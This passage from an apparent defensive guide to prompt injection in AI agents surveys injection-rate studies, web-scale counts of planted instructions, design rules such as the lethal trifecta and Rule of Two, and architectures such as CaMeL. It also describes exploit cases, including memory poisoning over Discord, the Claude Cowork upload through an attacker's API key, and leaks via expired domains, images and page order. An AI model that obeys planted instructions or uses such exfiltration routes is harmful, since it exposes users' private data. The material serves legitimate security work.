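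The same reasoning applies to an agent's own notes, because their content can come from a stranger. Check Point Research describes a test in which a user with no special privileges sent a series of ordinary Discord messages to OpenClaw, an AI agent. The agent gradually filled its long-term memory with notes from these messages, until it ranked the user's requests above its own rules and ran a harmful command it had previously refused.

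### The same text in 36 places

A model may obey instructions in one input far more often than in another, even if both inputs can carry them. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in October in *Where You Inject Matters*. They built three test environments, for coding, office workflow and general tool use, with 36 places where an outsider's text could appear. These included README files, team chat, hotel reviews, calendar entries, a wiki page and the memo line of an incoming bank transfer.

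The environments had 30 ordinary tasks and 24 harmful requests in total. The researchers kept the planted text identical and changed only where it appeared. They tested eight agents, but the one running GPT-4o did only the tool-use tasks. Scripts checked whether the harmful action had taken place. The published rates cover only runs in which the agent read the planted text, so a low rate can't be the result of agents not seeing it.

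In the coding tasks, an agent running GPT-5.4 obeyed injected text 2.6 times as often when it was in repository documentation (a README or a to-do file) as when it was in code or data files. When the text asked for an inventory of the project's files, the agent complied in 86% of cases from the README, 61% from the to-do file, 30% from data files and 19% from code files.

That ratio is an average over seven requests, whose results varied a good deal. A request to delete a system file never worked from any of the four places. A request to write a discriminatory scholarship program worked in 10% of cases from code files and never from the README. A team therefore can't assume that documentation is the more dangerous place for every kind of harm.

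One plausible explanation is that models have learned to act on documentation because it normally tells developers what to do. Guo and colleagues use "trust" to describe the pattern in the agents' behaviour, and did not measure anything inside the models that corresponds to it. To test whether reading order might explain the pattern, they ran one workflow task in all 24 possible orders and found that order made little difference.

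They also compared the four places with a tool description, which they left out of the main count of 36. GPT-5.4 obeyed text in the tool description at least 97% of the time for five of the seven coding requests. A team that has time to examine only a few inputs closely would do well to include its suppliers' tool descriptions.

Models differed in which inputs they were most susceptible to. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o was most susceptible to text on web pages, in local files and in reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to shared-drive documents and calendar entries. Overall rates varied even more, from near zero for GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of its coding runs, so its rates for documentation are based on very few cases. A team needs to know how often its agent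 opens an input as well as how often it follows the instructions there.

A low rate in these figures doesn't prove that an input is safe. GPT-5.4 obeyed text on the wiki page for only one of five harmful requests, and for that request in 9% of cases. But this result comes from one model, one wording and a small set of simulated tasks, and an attacker can try other wordings. It makes more sense to use such rates to decide which inputs to deal with first, and to measure them again whenever the model changes. The answers to the four questions stay the same when a company changes its model, provided that the harness and the permissions don't change.

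When an injection attempt failed, the agent had usually ignored the planted text rather than refused it. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o ignored the text in 81.3% of failed attempts, explicitly refused it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry out the request in the rest. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% of failed attempts and refused it in 33.2%. A security team searching logs for refusals to find injections would miss most of these attempts. An agent may have been reading planted instructions for months without any sign of it in its answers.

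### How common planted instructions are on the public web

Khodayari and Acharya, with two colleagues, measured how many such instructions people have already put on the public web. Their study, published in April, covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That sample contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. Many of these were tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so the researchers checked the matches, partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages (about one page in 124,000) across 285 hosts.

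The researchers found more instructions through Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. They searched those services specifically for likely injections, so the extra cases help show what people plant but not how common injections are.

In the Common Crawl sample, site owners placed 80.6% of the instructions, outside contributors such as people posting job adverts placed 17.6%, and commenters and other users placed 1.8%. A team that considers only vandals in comment sections would overlook the largest group. The instructions were repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them, and they tended to stay up. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then.

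Only 13 of the instructions were meant to extract data. The largest group, with 8,894 cases, was meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce rubbish. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyright, 3,100 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to promote a product, a source or a person. Some had more than one purpose. An agent that obeyed a typical instruction would be more likely to botch its task than to leak a password, though a botched task can still do harm.

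One page in 124,000 is too low an estimate of all planted instructions on the web. The search could miss unfamiliar wording and languages other than English, and it didn't cover images or most pages behind a login. A site can also show an instruction only to AI visitors. At the measured rate, an agent that read a thousand random pages a day would meet an instruction the researchers could detect only about once every four months. But real agents don't choose pages at random, and the counts leave out email, support tickets and shared drives, where an attacker can target one company.

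Google searched Common Crawl for prompt injections by matching known patterns, using its Gemini model to judge the intent of each passage, and having people check the results. It found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with a small number of crude attempts at theft or destruction. Scans of different editions of the archive showed the malicious category growing by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

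Check Point Research, part of a security company, reports a much larger increase, but in a different quantity. Among the prompts the company's products observed, the detection rate for long malicious texts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% in May, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point sees this as a sign of growing indirect injection, because long prompts more often include web pages, documents and tool results. That is reasonable, but the company also reports that prompts were getting longer as more organisations adopted agents. Some of the rise may therefore come from agents reading more outside material, even if the share of it containing attacks did not increase.

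### The user as a carrier

Users are entitled to direct the agent, but their messages still need checking because they can contain instructions from someone else. In an Anthropic exercise in February 2026, Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of a prompt that an employee had received by email. According to Anthropic, a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

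The 24 runs measure how reliably the agent complied once the employee had passed on the prompt. They don't show how many employees would fall for such an email, because the account of the exercise mentions only one who did. But by the four questions, that message could clearly carry instructions. An outsider wrote it, it was free text, and it reached the model unchanged. The only possible reviewer was an employee who had no reason to suspect it.

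Sometimes the user doesn't see the text. Microsoft (2026) found companies putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. A click opens the user's assistant with a prompt that the company has already filled in, so it looks like the user's own request. The prompt is meant to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. According to Check Point Research, these were legitimate businesses promoting themselves.

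A builder can handle the button more easily than the pasted email, because the harness can detect that a prompt arrived through a link. It can then show the user the full text and wait for confirmation, or refuse to save anything to memory based on that prompt. The harness may not be able to distinguish pasted text from typed text, so the writers field for user messages should read "the user, and anyone whose text the user passes on".

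## Limiting what an injected instruction can reach

Two products can read the same malicious email with very different results. Suppose a stranger sends an email with instructions to collect the user's recent invoices and send them to an outside address. For a product that reads each message separately and gives it one of five folder labels, the worst outcome is a message in the wrong folder. An assistant that can search the mailbox and send replies could do everything the stranger asked. The four questions about the input have the same answers for both products, because the writer and the text are the same.

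Agents differ in their reach, meaning the data they can read and the actions they can take when they process an input. Reach includes an agent's exits, which are any routes by which data can leave the system, such as an email, a link or a permitted web address. The application builder sets most of an agent's reach and can limit it without predicting how an attacker will word an instruction.

David C suggests estimating the possible damage by considering the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The estimate has to cover later steps too, because an instruction from a web page may still be in the context when the agent opens the payroll system ten minutes after reading it. Limiting the agent's permissions while it reads the page doesn't prevent this unless the harness clears the context before granting more.

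### Three published rules

An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three capabilities, Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any mechanism by which text or images that an attacker controls could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

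The rule is to remove at least one of them. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, and noted that the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. Vendors can't do this for users who mix tools from different suppliers, so he advises those users to avoid the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

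- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" covers any lasting effect, such as deleting a file or making a payment. A new session begins when the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not run on its own. It needs at least supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by "another reliable means of validation". Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it can browse the web and then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

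David C's rule for the NCSC comes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is reading someone else's text, it should have only that person's privileges. Nobody would give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so a model shouldn't have that access while reading an outsider's email. The rule sets privileges by who wrote each input instead of by counting properties. If the context contains text from several people, the rule most naturally means that the agent keeps only the privileges they all share.

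### The rules applied to an email assistant

Meta illustrates its rule with an imaginary assistant that reads new mail from anyone, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. The table compares that assistant with five more limited versions.

| Version of the assistant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privileges drop to the writer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail, searches the mailbox, sends to anyone | Fails | Fails | Fails |
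| The same, but the user approves every outgoing message | Passes only if the user catches every leak | Passes | Fails, because it can still search |
| Reads and searches, can delete and file messages, has no exit | Passes | Fails without supervision | Fails |
| Reads and searches, shows the user a plain-text summary, has no exit | Passes | Passes | Fails on a strict reading |
| Reads one stranger's message without mailbox access and sends an automatic reply | Passes | Passes | Fails if the reply carries the user's authority |
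| Reads one message without mailbox access and returns one of five labels | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The Rule of Two flags the assistant that can delete mail but cannot send data out, while the trifecta does not, because no data can leave. An attacker may still want to hide a message, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes among the likely aims of an attack on an email assistant, along with sending a coworker a request to approve something or ignore an alert. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, agreed that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's addition of state changes.

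However, Willison, posting as simonw (2025) in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram marked an agent as "safe" if it reads untrusted text and can act but has no private data. He pointed out that such an agent can still do harm. For example, a stranger might get the automatic reply in the table to promise a refund in the user's name. Meta does warn that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail, and that builders should also apply ordinary principles such as least privilege, which means giving each component only the access it needs.

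The NCSC's rule is the strictest. It prohibits even the assistant that only shows its user a summary, because a stranger has no right to search the user's mailbox. The remaining danger with that assistant is a misleading summary, which Meta counts among the less serious results of an injection. David C's example concerns "privileged tools", so a team could reasonably decide that a search is not privileged if only the user sees the results. That argument would be harder to make for deleting or sending email.

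Builders can easily misjudge a property, as one of Meta's remedies shows. Meta suggests that the assistant could keep its mailbox access and its ability to send if it processes new mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. But the inbox already contains messages from strangers, and a search can bring any of them into the context, so the filter has to apply to search results as well. Even then, a friend may forward a message that contains somebody else's instructions.

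### The objection that the rules exclude useful products

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an email assistant to answer a message by finding the information the sender wants in the user's recent mail. The assistant has to read an outsider's text, look through private messages and send a reply. Many people would buy an email assistant for this, but neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two allows it to do the task alone. Limiting it to replying to the original sender doesn't help, because the sender may be the attacker. The NCSC's rule would also stop a receipts agent from submitting a claim after reading a hotel receipt, because hotels have no right to file an employee's expenses.

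Meta concedes part of this objection: it expects its rule to fit some highly sought-after uses poorly, such as background processes in which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. Anthropic argues that people give up more by not deploying agents as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, so builders should cap the damage an agent can do and then deploy it.

The rules are less restrictive than they seem because they apply to a single session or set of permissions, and a builder can divide a product into several. One component could read the hotel receipt and return a date and an amount, and another, with no access to the receipt, could file the claim. Some products can't be divided this way, and for them the objection holds. David C answers that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

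Detecting injected instructions is currently a poor alternative to limiting what they can reach. Willison describes how 14 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though attack success rates for most had originally been reported as near zero.

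### Sources, permissions and credentials

An attack begins when text reaches the model, so the builder's first control is to remove inputs the agent doesn't need. This takes little work, and no attacker can use an input that the agent never reads. If the agent needs part of an input, the builder can narrow it instead. For an internal coding agent, Meta suggests filtering everything the agent reads by author and having people review data that the filter wrongly excluded. The drawback is that the agent sometimes lacks a document it could have used.

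Anthropic notes that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can write to it. Claude Cowork offers three permission settings for a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. A shortcut inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it, so Anthropic advises builders to find out where a shortcut leads before checking whether the agent may open it.

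Read-only access protects data from damage but not from theft, which requires only a way to read the data and send it out. Any limit on access must also cover every tool that can reach the same data. In November 2025, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that Google's Antigravity coding tool refused by default to open certain files, but its agent could read them with a different tool. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes the case and recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits.

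It is better still if the agent can't see the real credentials. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains how the web version of Claude Code does this when the agent saves code to GitHub. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and the network. It has only a credential of limited scope, which it presents to a proxy, a program between the sandbox and GitHub. The proxy checks the credential and the request, for example that the agent is writing only to the branch the user chose. It then attaches the real access token and forwards the request. An injected instruction can still make the agent misuse whatever access the proxy allows, but it can't make the agent reveal the token for use elsewhere.

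Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the agent a separate token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting those credentials. Some such protections are off by default. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw users have to turn on the containers that isolate its tool calls. An organisation deploying an agent should therefore check its actual settings.

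### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Many agents have to read untrusted text, so the builder's next option is to keep that text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

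| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though a bad request may select the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
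| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Corrupt the data passing through the program |
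| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Affect the step before the removal |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading today's calendar and then sending an email to the manager's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can alter the email's contents.

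A fixed plan protects less when the recipient's address comes from untrusted text. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich found this weakness in the dual LLM design, which Willison had proposed in 2023. If a user asks for a document to be sent to Bob at the address in the meeting notes, the model without tools has to find the address. An instruction in the notes can make it return a different one, and the planning model will send the document there without having seen anything suspicious.

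The same researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, published a design called CaMeL in 2025 to deal with this. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, it works in four steps:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When a step needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools.
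3. The interpreter records where each value came from. If an address came from an email, it counts as untrusted because the email does.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a policy. It might send mail to a known address without asking, but ask the user about an unknown one.

The last two steps improve on dual LLM. Ordinary code does the checking, so no wording in the email can override it. However, somebody has to write and maintain the policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge is a burden on users. A loose policy lets data out, while a strict one interrupts users so often that they may start approving everything.

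### What the separation costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, running each agent under CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The tests used no security policies, so these losses don't include any caused by a policy blocking or interrupting a task.

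Some of the loss occurs because CaMeL's planning model has to write code for tool results it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at a result and work out its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format to get reasonable performance, and a builder who adopts the design should expect to do the same.

They also found that CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend from single agents to groups. When one agent delegates a job to another, it may include text from a web page or database in its request, and the receiving agent treats the whole request as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more CaMeL agents with at least one untrusted tool, if the agents can carry out a reasonably wide range of requests. Their remedy is to send instructions and data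 between agents separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

On a second benchmark, with 949 attack attempts per model in each setup, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separated messages. On the professional tasks, separating the messages lowered task success by a further 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might have succeeded.

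The benchmarks may also make fixed plans look more practical than they are. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, point out that an innocent error, such as a missing software package, can derail an agent that can't change its plan. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark for these defences, require a change of plan or policy. Xiang and colleagues would let the agent revise its plan if another model, given limited, structured information instead of raw text, approves the change. This would make the agent more useful but would also let outside data influence the plan again.

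In October, *INFUSE* (2026) reported less favourable results. It tested five models with a CaMeL-style control and with Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to those its policy allows. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks. Progent also cut task success by 64–75% relative to the undefended agent on three of the four models with usable measurements. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own adaptations, which worked at the level of shell commands. One possible explanation is that a control with access only to commands has less information than an interpreter that tracks every value.

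These results suggest that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on the product. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data, so a flexible enough plan would barely limit it. A coding agent, by contrast, constantly has to react to what it finds. A builder should therefore test both usefulness and security on the product's own tasks, and should not assume that a published design keeps its guarantees once adapted.

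### Restricting exits

Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three parts of the trifecta to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to ChatGPT users in June 2026. The setting limits outgoing network requests that could carry sensitive data to an attacker, but it doesn't stop injections from reaching the model or affecting its answers. OpenAI's security chief said the setting was meant for people at elevated risk and reduced functionality somewhat. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against determined attempts to steal data.

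Limits on network access work only with limits on file access. An agent with open network access can send away any sensitive file it can read. Anthropic warns that an agent with restricted network access could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access if it can modify any file. Claude Code's sandbox therefore lets the agent change files only in its working folder and sends all network traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox.

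Finding every route by which data can leave is the hard part. According to Willison, any tool that can make a web request can provide one, even if it only loads an image or shows the user a link. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The message stayed inside the company, but it could include images hosted elsewhere, and data could leave when the user opened it and the mail program fetched them. The agent had no direct connection to the attacker, so a list of its network permissions would not have revealed this route.

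A list of permitted addresses can also become outdated. In September 2025, the security firm Noma reported that Salesforce's AgentForce displayed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. Noma's researchers registered it and received customers' contact details. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from generating links to untrusted domains. Antigravity's default list had a different fault. It included a site that lets anyone create an address and record the requests sent to it.

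An agent can leak information through its choice of pages, even if no address on the list is bad. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used those links to obtain a user's name, home city and employer, because the order in which Claude opened pages could encode data. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following such links.

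### The Claude Cowork flaw

Anthropic built Claude Cowork for people who aren't programmers, so it gave Cowork a stronger boundary than Claude Code's. The first version ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own. On the user's computer, it could access only the folder the user had chosen and Cowork's own settings. It could connect only to a short list of addresses, including Anthropic's programming interface, which Cowork needs to reach the model.

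Two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated how an attacker could steal a user's files. The user connected a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file from the internet that contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload one of the user's documents to that account without asking the user for approval. The document contained financial figures and partial social security numbers.

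PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, it also got Claude Opus 4.5, which it considered more resistant to injection, to send out customer records by the same route, so choosing a stronger model would not have blocked that route.

The virtual machine worked as designed. The proxy that controlled network traffic allowed the upload because its destination, Anthropic's address, was on the list. That address answers requests to the model, but it also stores files for whichever customer's key comes with the request. When Anthropic permitted the address so that Claude could work, it also permitted uploads to any Anthropic account.

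Anthropic used to think of the list of permitted addresses as a filter on destinations, but now recommends treating each entry as a "capability grant". Permitting an address gives the agent every function available there, including those the builder never intended it to use. A team should therefore write down what the agent could do at each address and whose account could receive the data. A file-sharing service may be acceptable if the agent can use only the company's account, but if it can use anyone's, it can send data outside the company.

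Anthropic's fix was to add a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data. The check has to happen on the user's side because, to Anthropic's servers, an upload by Cowork looks the same as one by any other customer.

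The virtual machine and other widely used isolation software held up, but the proxy Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic concludes that builders reviewing similar products should spend more time on their own code than on the standard components.

PromptArmor wrote that researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the underlying flaw in Claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025 and places the flaw in Claude Code. Anthropic had advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive local files, but also encouraged them to let it organise their desktops. Users could not see that a permitted address could accept uploads to a stranger's account, whereas Anthropic could change the proxy.

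### Asking for approval

If a product needs untrusted input, private data and the ability to act, the remaining control is to ask a person before the agent does anything consequential. The protection depends on whether the person notices a bad request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of requests. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so a user who read every one would still approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone does not show that users were careless.

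Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports more direct evidence from a later experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

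The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary developers. But the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, which aren't limited to paid testers. Many real users also turn off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

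A sandbox improves security mainly by limiting what the agent can reach. It also lets the agent ask for permission less often, which should help users judge each request more carefully. If the agent can't reach anything important, it doesn't need permission for each step. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84%. That figure doesn't measure attacks prevented, and Anthropic hasn't shown that users judge the remaining requests more carefully.

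What users are asked to approve also seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that users think about a plan before answering, but it doesn't prove that they would spot an attack in one, because plans are easier to disagree with for reasons unrelated to security. A builder could ask the user to approve a plain-language description of the whole task, and then use ordinary code to keep the agent within it.

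A model can also review each action. Anthropic has made this the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In the same study, its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

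Approval is most useful when the user can see what will happen and is qualified to judge it. A developer can usually read a shell command, but many office workers can't, so Anthropic chose a fixed boundary for Cowork. Almost anyone can check the recipient and amount of a payment. An email is harder to review, because even a vigilant user may miss data hidden in the draft. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a user can review a draft fairly easily in a desktop mail program but may struggle when a smartwatch reads it aloud.

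## What the model provider's safeguards cover

Limits on an agent's reach cap the harm a successful injection can do, while the model provider's safeguards make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction. Providers have made a lot of progress in the past year, and published attack success rates are now close to zero for some models and settings. But in February 2026, one provider's own tests still produced a rate above 50% in a different setting, against an attacker with more attempts. A product team therefore needs to know how a published rate was measured before relying on it.

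### Training, classifiers and monitoring

An application builder can write instructions around a model, but the provider controls the model itself. Providers train models to rank instructions by source, so that the builder's instructions outrank the user's and text on a web page has no authority. They also train models to recognise planted instructions. Anthropic does this for Claude, monitors live traffic to block attacks, and has outside testers attack its systems.

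In outline, the provider writes practice tasks that contain attacks, such as a mailbox in which one email contains a command unrelated to the user's request. It runs the model on these tasks many times and reinforces the runs in which the model finishes the user's job and ignores the command. The quality of the tasks depends on the attacks in them, so providers need a steady supply of new attacks. OpenAI has automated the search for them with GPT-Red, a model that looks for ways to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another.

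Training makes a model less likely to obey a planted instruction but can't rule it out. Anthropic says the same of all its model-level defences, which change how an agent tends to behave without limiting what it is able to do.

Classifiers, the small models that screen text for attacks, are a separate layer, and builders can run their own. Builders usually can't run probes, which Anthropic also lists among its defences. A probe looks for signs of trouble in the numbers a model computes as it runs, and customers of a hosted model can't access those numbers.

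Monitoring is the other job a provider is best placed to do. A builder has only its own logs, while a provider handles traffic from many customers and may notice the same planted text reaching several of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring as one of four layers, along with model alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block output.

Customers don't necessarily get all of these layers. Anthropic's scanning of tool results, for example, is part of Claude Code and Claude Cowork. A bank that runs the same model in its own harness may have nothing scanning its support tickets. When The Decoder reported in July that Anthropic considered Claude Opus 5 nearly immune to prompt injection, that assessment applied to Anthropic's own software.

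The provider also does not know some things the builder knows, such as what each writer may legitimately tell the agent. General training cannot teach a model one company's rules, so the builder has to supply them, preferably in code.

### What the providers' rules say about tool results

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document about how their models should behave, and both documents cover instructions that appear in tool results.

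OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the builder's instructions, then the user's. In the 2025 editions, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. Someone higher in the chain can delegate authority to them, for example when a user asks a coding agent to follow the setup steps in a file.

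The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule. It calls Anthropic, the builder and the user Claude's "principals". Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them when it decides what its principals would want, rather than simply carry them out. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes how it trains its models.

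This rule deals fairly well with the expense policy on the shared drive. The nightly cap on hotel charges is information relevant to the employee's request, so the agent can apply it without treating the document as a source of commands. The rule is harder to apply when the user delegates vaguely. An employee who tells an agent to "deal with this ticket" has asked it to act on a stranger's text without saying how far to go. For uncertain cases, the constitution favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed", which protects the user only if the model identifies the case as uncertain.

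Builders can undermine the ranking by accident. If a harness copies an employee's job title from a staff directory into the builder's own instructions, even a model that follows the chain of command perfectly will give the title the same authority as those instructions. The same text should have no authority, and would have none in a tool result. A team can use the inventory to find outside text that the harness has put in the wrong place, which is usually easy to fix.

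Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Only tests can show how often the models behave that way.

### Recent results

Providers publish most of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI published one, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, on October 7, 2026. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35.

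The indirect figure is the relevant one for an agent that reads email. A team that saw only the direct figure would think the model about 290 times more resistant to indirect attacks than it is.

Indirect attacks were already succeeding more often than direct ones in August. TechRepublic reports that direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The other two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had indirect rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. These are shares of attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic rightly warns against reading them as the probability of a breach in a real product.

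Anthropic's July figures for Opus 5 look better. The Decoder reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A result of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent will meet, a test of that size would still have a 5% chance of finding nothing even with a true rate of 2.3%. The scenarios aren't a random sample, though, because real attackers will look for attacks the testers didn't think of.

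Attack success rates for two models are comparable only if both measure the same thing, such as the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card for Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is a share of attempts, attacks succeeded an average of 0.8 times per scenario, which would be worrying. If it is a share of scenarios, attackers succeeded in fewer than one scenario in 240, even with 200 attempts at each.

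Both companies have released stronger models since then. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. A team that launches on one of these models should take its figures from that model's card and not assume that they improved. Mowshowitz explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI found regressions in GPT-6.2's resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks and indirect injections are different attacks, but these regressions show that a more capable model can be weaker in some respects than the one it replaces.

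### The same model in different settings

A model's prompt injection results can vary widely between types of product. The clearest published example is Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic broke down its February 2026 results by setting, number of attempts, and whether its additional safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without those safeguards.

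When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without the safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without them and 57.1% with them. The safeguards cut the 200-attempt rate by about a quarter, which is useful but far from solving the problem.

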